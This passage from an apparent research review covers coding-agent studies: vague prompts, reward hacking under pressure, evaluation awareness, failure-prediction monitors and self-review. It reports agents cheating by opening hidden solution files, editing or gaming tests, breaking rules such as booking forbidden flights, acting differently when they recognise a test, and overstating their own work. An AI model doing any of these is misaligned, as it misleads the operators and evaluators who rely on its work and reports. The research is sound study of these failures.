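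The researchers then shortened 381 benchmark issues to match the real requests. Success rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, about 9 points for bug fixes and 4 for new features. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven models on both versions, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%.

Stating the desired behaviour in the prompt raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and explaining the reason for a new feature raised success by up to 7 points. Steps to reproduce the bug and descriptions of the computing environment made the prompt longer without measurable benefit. Only about 5% of real requests included the desired behaviour or the reason. In the billing example, the firm should state the desired behaviour, such as "a customer who clicks twice should still pay once".

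*Asking What Matters* (2026) sorted the gaps that expert reviewers had found in 112 poorly specified issues from SWE-bench Verified. The most common gap, in 65% of the issues, was missing information about the error itself. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because they kept the description of the observed failure in every version of a bug report. A developer should say what goes wrong before saying what ought to happen.

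The 6.4-point drop is probably larger than it would be in a real session, where a developer can read the first attempt and add what was missing. It may also include runs in which the agent made a sensible choice but failed the tests. Even careful writers leave such choices open. *TestJack* (2026) audited DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with prompts written from scratch, and classified 29 of its 113 tasks as underspecified. In two of those tasks, the prompt had two coherent readings, and the reference solution followed one while every audited run followed the other.

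### Unclear goals and unstated rules

Leaving out a rule has a different effect from leaving out the goal. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. They wrote seven versions of each. One was complete, and each of the others made one kind of information ambiguous or removed it:

- The goal is the result that the user wants. A request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary, or named the file without saying what to do with it.
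- The context is what the agent needs to know to produce the result, such as which of several sales records is authoritative.
- The constraints are the rules about what the agent may read, change or do without approval.

Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. The success test always used the complete specification, so an agent could fail by breaking a rule that nobody had given it. The last column estimates what would have happened if someone had answered the agents' questions.

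| What was unclear | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both | Did both, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
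| Rules, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal is unclear, an operator will usually notice the failure because the work is unfinished or obviously wrong. When the prompt left out the rules, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. The finished file could look perfect even if the agent had read protected data to make it.

Violation rates should be lower in everyday work, because the researchers built every task with tools that could reach protected information or act outside the rules. It also seems unfair to call an agent disobedient for breaking an unstated rule, but the operator bears the consequences either way. When the instructions stated the rules, the same agents followed them 98.7% of the time.

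Incomplete instructions also changed which model did best. GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller relative Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models across the incomplete versions. Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on incomplete versions by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Shi and Assunção found that a general ranking usually identifies the better model for a particular software issue, but this may not hold when users give the models less information than the benchmark did.

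### When agents ask

An agent that notices a gap can ask about it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment nobody replied, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate what answers would have been worth, the researchers replaced the result of every run that asked with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. The estimated gain is the average of

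C × (F − J)

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, F is the success rate with complete instructions, and J is 1 if the original run succeeded and 0 if it failed.

The gain was 24.1 points when the goal was missing and 3.2 when the rules were missing. No run with missing rules succeeded, so J was always 0. If F was near its overall average of 76.5%, about 4% of those runs asked a question. The low rate is understandable, since an agent can keep working without the rules but not without the goal. Even these estimated gains may be too high, because they assume that one question gets the agent everything it lacked, including things it never asked about.

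Whether an agent asked for missing information depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete prompts, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. On these prompts, NullClaw's measured success rate was 2.3 percentage points lower than Codex's, but it would have been 6.4 points higher than Codex's if someone had answered the questions. An operator who leaves an agent to work overnight might therefore choose a different harness than an operator who can reply within minutes.

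The rates at which agents ask questions aren't directly comparable across studies, because some experiments invite questions. *LHAW* (2026) tells agents that critical information may be missing and gives them a tool for asking the user. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous data-science tasks, tests agents both without an invitation and with permission to ask one question of under 50 words. It also counts questions on fully specified tasks, since an agent that always asks would look good on ambiguous ones.

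Asking too many questions is a problem. According to *CONTRA* (2026), models that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while ClarifyGPT, an older method, asks many unnecessary ones. CONTRA writes programs based on different possible answers to a question and checks whether they behave differently. For the double-charging bug, one version might refund past customers and another might only prevent future double charges, so the question is worth asking. If both versions behaved the same way, the answer wouldn't matter. On a benchmark of coding requests, CONTRA found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands, another coding harness.

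### Rules and pressure

Framing experiments measure misconduct, so each task has to give the agent a chance to misbehave. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used the puzzle games Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. They hid a file containing the solution and planted a bug in the game's code. Software recorded a hack whenever an agent opened the file or exploited the bug, so nobody had to judge its intentions.

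The researchers varied the prompt on two separate scales, with three levels each. For rules, the prompt gave only the rules of the game, told the agent to follow them, or explicitly forbade hacking. For stress, it told the agent to win, promised rewards and punishments, or said that the agent would be replaced if it lost. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Codex, played each game ten times at each level.

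Stricter rules reduced hacking in all five models, but some hacking continued even when the prompt forbade it. Stress had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under higher stress. In a separate experiment, harder puzzles led to more hacking for most models and games. Some recorded hacks may have been harmless exploration, because opening the solution file counted as a hack whether or not the agent used what it found.

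*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) found that agents broke more rules under pressure, but the pressure came from the task itself. In one example, a traveller had to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., a rule prohibited flying, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent searched the trains, found none that would arrive in time, and booked a flight as an "exception". Some tasks could not be completed within the rules, and for those the correct response was to refuse and explain why.

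Jiang and Tang measured the share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step, averaged over the run. Raising the pressure from low to high reduced this share from 71% to 55% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o reached its goal more often under high pressure (69% of the time, compared with 61% under low pressure) because the measure of success ignored broken rules. Repeating the rules prominently in GPT-4o's instructions didn't help. Under high pressure, it followed 51% of them with the reminders and 55% without.

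Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, found that stating the goal explicitly also increased misconduct. They used 16 scenarios in coding, cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, in which the agent's task or its own survival conflicted with an ethical limit. The agent had three acceptable tools and three harmful ones, and could finish with one tool of either kind. Runs ended with the harmful action 70.3% of the time when the goal was explicit and 44.2% when it was implicit. The researchers suggest that a clear goal may seem to justify aggressive methods, while uncertainty makes agents cautious.

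Wang and colleagues chose the conditions to provoke as much misconduct as possible, and an agent that picked one of the two finishing tools at random would score 50%, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents misbehave at work. The result also isn't a good reason to give vague instructions. In *AM-Bench*, unclear goals sharply reduced the amount of finished work, and agents followed the rules slightly less often than with complete instructions.

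Other changes in the same scenarios had large effects. The misconduct rate was 57.6% when the prompt made the agent responsible for the outcome and 76.9% when it made the user responsible. It was 70.3% when lives or major losses were at stake and 88.2% when the worst outcome was a small fine. These agents therefore misbehaved less often when the stakes were higher, although people usually expect pressure to have the opposite effect.

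*Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (Mouzouni, 2026) found in about 10,000 trials that redefining the goal changed agents' conduct, while incentives and deadlines had no detectable effect.

### A registered test of pressure

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, registered their predictions before running the main coding experiment, which reduced the risk of finding an apparent effect by chance after trying many comparisons. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. For example, one specification required the agent to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but one test passed only if the code rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama" as a palindrome.

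Ozer and Nti instructed the agent to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and told it that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. One test was faulty, so an honest agent couldn't meet all three requirements. They counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the tests or wrote code that passed the faulty one. They compared three levels of pressure (none, repeated failure and criticism, and a threat of shutdown), with and without a notice that a human auditor would review every change.

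Across 600 runs, cheating varied much more between models than between prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Pressure multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.76, and the auditor notice lowered them by 40%.

Neither effect passed the registered test. The p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the wording made no difference, was 0.046 for pressure and 0.060 for the auditor. Ozer and Nti had registered four predictions, and running more tests makes a chance result more likely, so they used the Holm correction. It multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by 4, the next by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. Pressure had the third smallest, so its corrected value was about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. The auditor's was also about 0.09, because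 under this method a larger p-value cannot have a smaller corrected value.

Pressure may still have an effect. Among the three models that cheated, the rate was 68% without pressure, 86% after repeated failure and 67% with the shutdown threat. Averaging the two kinds of pressure hid this difference. The researchers noticed the pattern afterwards, so another experiment would have to confirm it. The auditor notice reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating from 97% of runs to 75%, but hardly changed DeepSeek's or Qwen's.

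A clearer instruction worked much better than either. Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling the agent to follow the specification over any test that contradicted it, leave that test failing, and explain the conflict. They also told the agent that reporting a conflict was acceptable. No model cheated in the 280 runs with this addition. In the matching runs without it, five models cheated, and those five did so 88% of the time. The researchers had added two of the five to the study later.

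Much of what looked like dishonesty was therefore a response to contradictory instructions, although the agents usually recognised the contradiction and often didn't explain it clearly to the user. The addition both set a priority and gave permission to report failure, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The permission might explain why the addition worked so well when Jiang and Tang's reminders didn't, because a reminder repeats what the agent mustn't do without covering what to do when the goal can't be met.

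GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, so asking the agent about its principles would not have revealed the problem.

### Why the studies disagree about pressure

"Pressure" means something different in each of these experiments, and so does misconduct.

| Study | What changed | What counted as misconduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
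| Roth and colleagues | Promised rewards, punishments or replacement | Opening a solution file or exploiting a bug | Little change, with less hacking in two models |
| Jiang and Tang | Conflict between the goal and the rules | Breaking rules during the run | More broken rules in all five models |
| Wang and colleagues | Seriousness of the consequences | Finishing with a harmful action | Less misconduct when stakes were higher |
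| Ozer and Nti | Past failures and criticism, or a shutdown threat | Editing tests or passing the faulty one | More cheating, but not significant after correction |

Roth and colleagues changed a few words in the prompt but left the game unchanged, and the agent could still win honestly. Jiang and Tang changed the task so that following the rules became difficult or impossible. An agent may respond little to a threat and still break a rule that blocks its goal, so Jiang and Tang's result is better evidence about conflicting requirements than about stressful language.

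The choice of models matters because pressure can't raise a cheating rate that is already 100%, and it reveals little about a model that never cheats. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the two Claude models never cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the models added later, cheated in all 120 of its runs. An average over several models depends heavily on how many of them are at these extremes. Jiang and Tang's models, which include GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, are also much older than Ozer and Nti's.

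Small samples can hide moderate effects. Roth and colleagues' design has 30 runs per model at each stress level. If a model hacks in about half of them, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real change of 15 points. Wang and colleagues ran each model 400 times in their main experiment, but always on the same 16 scenarios. Their estimates are therefore precise for those scenarios and much less informative about new ones.

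The effect of a sentence can also depend on what came before it. Ozer and Nti gave seven models a questionnaire about choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later. Adding a sentence about pressure to a fresh conversation increased a standard measure of impatience by a factor of 2.8. When the same sentence followed an earlier set of answers, the measure increased by a factor of 12.6. The models may have taken the repeated questions as a request for different answers. An agent could therefore respond differently to a threat after several rounds of criticism than to the same threat in the opening prompt.

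Across these studies, conflicting instructions cause trouble more consistently than urgent or threatening language does. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that pressure makes agents cheat, or that it's harmless. The firm in the billing example can reasonably mention its noon deadline, but it should also say whether it prefers a correct partial repair to one that merely passes every test.

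### When the setting looks like a test

A possible weakness of all these experiments is that the agent may recognise them as tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. Ozer and Nti saw an obvious case in a pilot study that used chat services with memory of earlier conversations, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 output the question "Is this connecting to your reward hacking paper?"

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, warns that a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no real consequences. The rate of misconduct measured in a test may therefore be lower than the rate in real use or, in an artificial scenario, higher.

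Anthropic's own publications suggest that the problem affects current safety testing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some staged situations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), citing a 2026 Anthropic publication, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

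Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found at most small effects on their answers. The two groups used different models and measured different things, so both could be right.

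Testers can't tell whether a model has recognised a test just by reading its reasoning, because it may not write that it has. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* found such remarks extremely rarely in its tests and treats the count as a lower bound on how often models recognised one. Ozer and Nti drew no conclusion from such remarks because their coders found so few.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of the runs it takes to be real work, and never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see violations in only 1% of runs, while an operator whose work looks real will see them in 10%. Running more of the same tests will make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

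An agent's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for judging its conduct than for judging its skill. An agent can't fix a difficult bug just by recognising that the bug comes from a benchmark, although it could perform below its ability or look for the stored answer. A good score on a sound test still shows that the agent can do the work, but a clean safety record in tests is weaker evidence that it will follow the rules afterwards.

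The firm's records of ordinary work avoid much of this difficulty, because they don't depend on the agent mistaking a test for real work. But if the firm has given the agent only small repairs and no access to customers' money, the records contain little evidence about what it would do with that access.

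## Predicting which runs will fail

The firm's records show how often its agent fails, but a programmer with a new bug wants to know whether the next run will fail. She can ask before the run whether the task is too hard for the agent, during the run whether this attempt has gone wrong, and afterwards whether the patch is correct. Researchers call all three failure prediction and usually score them with AUROC, but a predictor that does well at one can be useless for another.

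### How hard the task is

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether an agent will solve a software task that no agent has tried. They use item response theory, a method from exam scoring, which gives each agent an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, β:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

An agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals the agent's ability. The chance is 73% if the agent's ability is one point higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two points higher.

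Ge and colleagues estimated agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties from published benchmark results, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a task's difficulty from its features. Language models produced the features, either by turning the task's text into a list of numbers or by grading the task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. To predict whether an agent will succeed at a new task, the method combines the formula's difficulty estimate with the agent's known ability.

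On SWE-bench Verified tasks not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.841. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate had an AUROC of 0.718. Predictions that used difficulties estimated from the agents' actual results on those tasks reached 0.945, so the task features closed about half the gap between the baseline and that figure.

An operator would predict failures less accurately than the 0.841 AUROC suggests, because that result relied on the reference solution and its tests, which don't exist for an unfixed bug. With only the text of the issue, the AUROC was 0.786. When Ge and colleagues trained the formula on three benchmarks and applied it to a fourth, their best method scored lower still, with 0.696 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, a benchmark that tests speeding up programs. A firm's private code is probably more like an unfamiliar benchmark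 than like new tasks from a familiar one.

Other attempts have the same limits. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) predicts success from features fixed before the run, but some of those features describe the reference patch. *Messier* (2026) found that predicting difficulty across benchmarks from task descriptions barely beat a simple baseline, though the descriptions were more useful for ranking tasks within a single benchmark. Shi and Assunção's predictors reached an AUROC of only about 0.62, compared with about 0.92 for a score based on each issue's measured difficulty.

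Ge and colleagues also treat an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and another for the harness. This method achieved an AUROC of 0.930 on new pairings of a model and a harness that each appeared elsewhere in the data, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used only each task's average success rate. Adding the two numbers assumes that a better harness helps every model equally. With Huang and colleagues' incomplete prompts, however, switching harness helped one model and hurt another. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail more often as companies train models together with their own harnesses.

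Predictions of this quality can help a firm sort a long list of bugs into those worth giving to an agent and those better left to a programmer. They are too rough to rely on for a single important bug, and they can't distinguish two runs on the same bug, because both get the same score.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

A predictor can seem to detect failing runs when it only identifies hard tasks. Shi and Assunção illustrate this problem with an imaginary example, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows it with real runs. One agent attempted two tasks from the Django web framework ten times each, solving the easier task nine times and the harder one once. Suppose a predictor gives each run its task's failure rate as a risk score, 0.1 for the easier task and 0.9 for the harder, regardless of what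 happens in the run.

Pairing each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful ones gives 100 pairs. A pair counts as correct if the failed run has the higher risk score, and a tie counts as half.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Easier task | 81 | 81 |
| Harder task | Harder task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easier task | Easier task | 9 | 4.5 |
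| Easier task | Harder task | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but only 0.50 within either task, the same as guessing, because all runs of the same task get the same score. The score therefore can't help someone decide which runs of a task to stop.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call the AUROC over all runs "pooled", and they separate it into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks

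Within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same model, and w is the share of pairs it covers. (In a collection with several models, the pairs "across tasks" also include runs of one task by different models.) In the Django example, w is 18%. In a large collection it is tiny, because most pairs of runs come from different tasks. It was at most 0.07% in the collections the researchers examined. At that share, a monitor could improve from guessing to perfection within every task and raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004, if the comparisons across tasks stayed the same.

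They measured within-task AUROC on sets of runs in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly, using only tasks with both successes and failures.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Model–task pairs with mixed results | Within-task AUROC early in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 Llama-3 models | 22.0% | 0.52–0.54 |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.6% | 0.49–0.50 |
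| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 21.9% | 0.50–0.54 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 | 40.6% | 0.51 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 34.8% | 0.51 |

The predictors for the first three collections used visible features of the run, such as error messages, repetition and the variety of tools, while those for the last two used the model's internal activity. The tests on Laguna-XS.2 could rule out an early within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weak signal of 0.53.

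Knowing the task helped much more. A score based only on each model's past failure rate at each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs. On LiveClawBench, which covers ten kinds of work, the benchmark's difficulty and subject labels scored 0.826, while predictors based on the start of the run scored at most 0.752. Pooled figures alone would therefore favor the labels as a monitor, although they are the same for every run of a task.

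Published monitors had the same weakness. The researchers rebuilt Automata, which had a reported pooled AUROC of 0.799 on SWE-agent runs. Their version scored 0.806 on complete runs, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. They also ran the released version of EarlyEval. Its pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC after the first step was between 0.49 and 0.52.

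Some monitors also seem better than they are because of when in a run they are tested. Automata's original evaluation checks runs at fixed fractions of their length. Nobody can tell when a live run is 25% complete, because its final length is unknown, and length is related to failure. The within-task AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 at a fixed turn that showed about as much of the run.

### When a monitor has something to see

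Signs of failure become clearer as a run continues. Among 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, where 0.5 is chance. FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts unpromising runs, reportedly cuts token use by 15% to 20%. This is compatible with the weak early results because the system raises no alarms in the first 20 steps and also uses signs of progress on tests.

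Failures of stronger models are harder to spot. On LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest of the 17 models and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause. But most of the collections come from models well behind the current leaders, and this pattern gives no reason to expect early monitoring to work better on newer models.

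Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of information helps. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many different tasks each policy solved. A round-robin policy tried the tasks in turn, while an allocation policy favoured tasks with the best expected chance of success per token, estimated from another model's results on the same tasks. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved an average of 162 tasks under allocation and 53 under round-robin. A policy given the true success rates in advance solved 173.

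Stopping suspicious runs did not help. On 250 held-out tasks, a policy that stopped runs flagged by Automata after five turns solved no more tasks than round-robin and 17 to 49 fewer than allocation, depending on the budget. Combining the monitor with allocation solved slightly fewer tasks than allocation alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers simulated monitors with known accuracy to find out how good one would have to be for early stopping to improve on allocation. The threshold was a within-task AUROC of about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, and about 0.84 with 10 million. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On the SWE-rebench tasks, even a perfect monitor gained nothing until the budget reached 25 million tokens. One likely reason is that allocation already avoids most hopeless tasks, leaving fewer bad runs to stop.

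These results apply best to an operator with many tasks, a limited budget and a record of earlier attempts. A firm with one new billing bug has no such record, and using results from a different setting can make allocation worse. On SWE-rebench, allocation solved 52.5 tasks when it started with no assumptions about difficulty, and 46.1 when it started from the SWE-agent results. The policies also used each task's average cost across all recorded runs, which a real operator wouldn't know in advance. The experiment doesn't measure the value of monitoring for destructive commands.

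### The harm a false alarm can do

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that responding to an alarm by warning the agent and letting the run continue can make matters worse. They trained a small model, called a critic, to predict failure from the steps of a run. When it predicted failure, the software either added a warning or undid the agent's last action and made the agent try again. The critic's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94, but this figure is pooled over tasks, so some of it may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

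On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7 succeeded 70.3% of the time with or without this intervention. Qwen-3-8B's success rate fell by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the intervention.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the effect with three rates. The baseline failure rate, p, is how often the agent fails when left alone. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failures that become successes with intervention, and the disruption rate, d, is the share of successes that become failures. The success rate then changes by

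p × r − (1 − p) × d

so intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 simulated household tasks, the failure rate p was about 89%, the recovery rate r about 12% and the disruption rate d about 56%. The failure rate was above the 82% threshold, so intervention should have helped, and the success rate rose by 4.7 points. At these recovery and disruption rates, intervention helps when almost every run is failing anyway, but it would lower the success rate by about 29 points for an agent that fails 40% of the time.

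The rates r and d include chance variation, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time without any intervention. If an agent with a 60% chance of success on every run repeats a set of tasks without intervention, 60% of its earlier failures become successes and 40% of its earlier successes become failures. A pilot would record these changes as recovery and disruption. The two effects cancel in the formula, so the overall change is still meaningful, but a high value of d doesn't prove that warnings derailed that many runs. The pilot's estimate of d is also rough, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time gives only five or six successes in one pass through 50 tasks.

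Other tests suggest that the interruptions themselves caused the harm. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions correctly without interventions, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with equally frequent random ones. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already right. After one action was undone, the agent might abandon a correct answer, start an unnecessary search and trigger more alarms.

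Even perfect alarms would have gained only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, while letting two runs finish and always choosing the better one would have gained 7 to 11. The agents in this study are weaker than the current leaders, and newer ones may handle interruptions better. A firm can test this by running the same tasks with and without the alarm, as Vasudev and colleagues recommend.

### Whether the finished patch is correct

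Someone has to judge which of two finished runs is better, and the cheapest judge would be another copy of the agent. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this kind of judge on 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks with GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One copy of each model wrote the patch, and another estimated its probability of success.

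Before the run, the estimating agent could read the code and its history but couldn't change or run anything. During the run, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the patch. In a separate version of the review, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table gives average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
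|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models were badly overconfident. Some of the gap may come from the benchmark, since OpenAI later judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to be broken. But broken tasks can't explain all of it, because even if 30 of the 100 tasks had been impossible, GPT-5.2 Codex would have passed 35 of the other 70, or 50%, still far below 73%.

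The estimates were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. Those made after seeing the patch were no better than those made before any work began, and may have been worse. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of an underlying setting would be hard to find. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reasonable-looking patch distracts from what made the task difficult.

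Claude's confidence usually fell during a run, and its average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The drop was similar in successful and failed runs, so it did not predict failure. An operator who stopped every run with falling confidence would have stopped most of the successful ones.

The AUROCs are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks and each model succeeded on between 22 and 35 of them. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2 Codex's review runs from 0.46 to 0.70, and none of the differences between methods is statistically clear for any one model. The overconfidence is much better established than any ranking of the methods. Each model attempted each task only once, so the study can't give a within-task AUROC, and some of the weak signal it found may reflect differences in task difficulty.

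### Looking for bugs, or just recalibrating

Telling reviewers to find bugs changed what some of them noticed. One task was to make a book-search service return an extra identifier. The patch, a single line that added the identifier to a list, failed. A reviewer with ordinary instructions was 85% confident in it. A reviewer told to find bugs traced the data further, found that another function would still leave the identifier out, and was only 25% confident.

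Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the new instruction lowered the reviewer's estimates on good and bad patches. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the instruction made it no better at telling the two apart.

Recalibration could achieve the same for this model without a second review. The researchers used Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success and uses it to adjust each new estimate. This reduced the model's average calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding review. But recalibration keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58 and the estimates are still little help in choosing which patches to read.

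The instruction may have made the other two models' estimates better at separating bad patches from good ones. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5, but the difference between bad and good patches is not statistically significant for either model.

When several models agreed on a prediction, they were usually wrong. Before the run, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding review, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement between reviewers therefore isn't a good reason to skip looking at a patch, although disagreement is a reason to look at one.

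### Newer models as judges of their own work

Newer models have mixed records at judging their own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to score their own attempts at rebuilding existing programs and compared these scores with results from hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated, and sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated, typically by more than 10 points. On the source code of the PHP language, however, Opus 5 and Sol each guessed around 70 when their actual scores were 7 and 14.5. The self-scoring comparison was a preliminary part of a study about something else, but it suggests that not all models are overconfident.

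Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a much larger test of review. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each judged 2,180 finished pieces of code. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. This pairing controls for task difficulty, as within-task AUROC does.

The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The reviewers judged both sides correctly in 4% to 19% of the pairs. A firm that switched from a lenient reviewer to a strict one would catch more bad patches, but mostly because the strict reviewer would reject more patches of every kind.

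An agent's own tests and reports are weak evidence too. In one task from *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, Claude Opus 5.5 built a system for splitting donations, with 267 passing tests, even though the program could already split them. In another task, its report began "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known labelling problems remained.

Such mistakes matter more when later work depends on them. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real projects. The agents built on their own earlier code, and hidden tests checked each step, but the agents didn't see the results. They completed 51% of the chains on average. They failed about twice as often on requests that began from broken code as on those that began from working code. This was partly because the requests after a mistake were harder, but agents failed the same requests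 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the original developers' code.

Reliable feedback from outside the agent helped. In a variant of the experiment, the agent received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and could attempt one repair. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs sometimes broke other features. For the two models tested, one round of feedback that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message.

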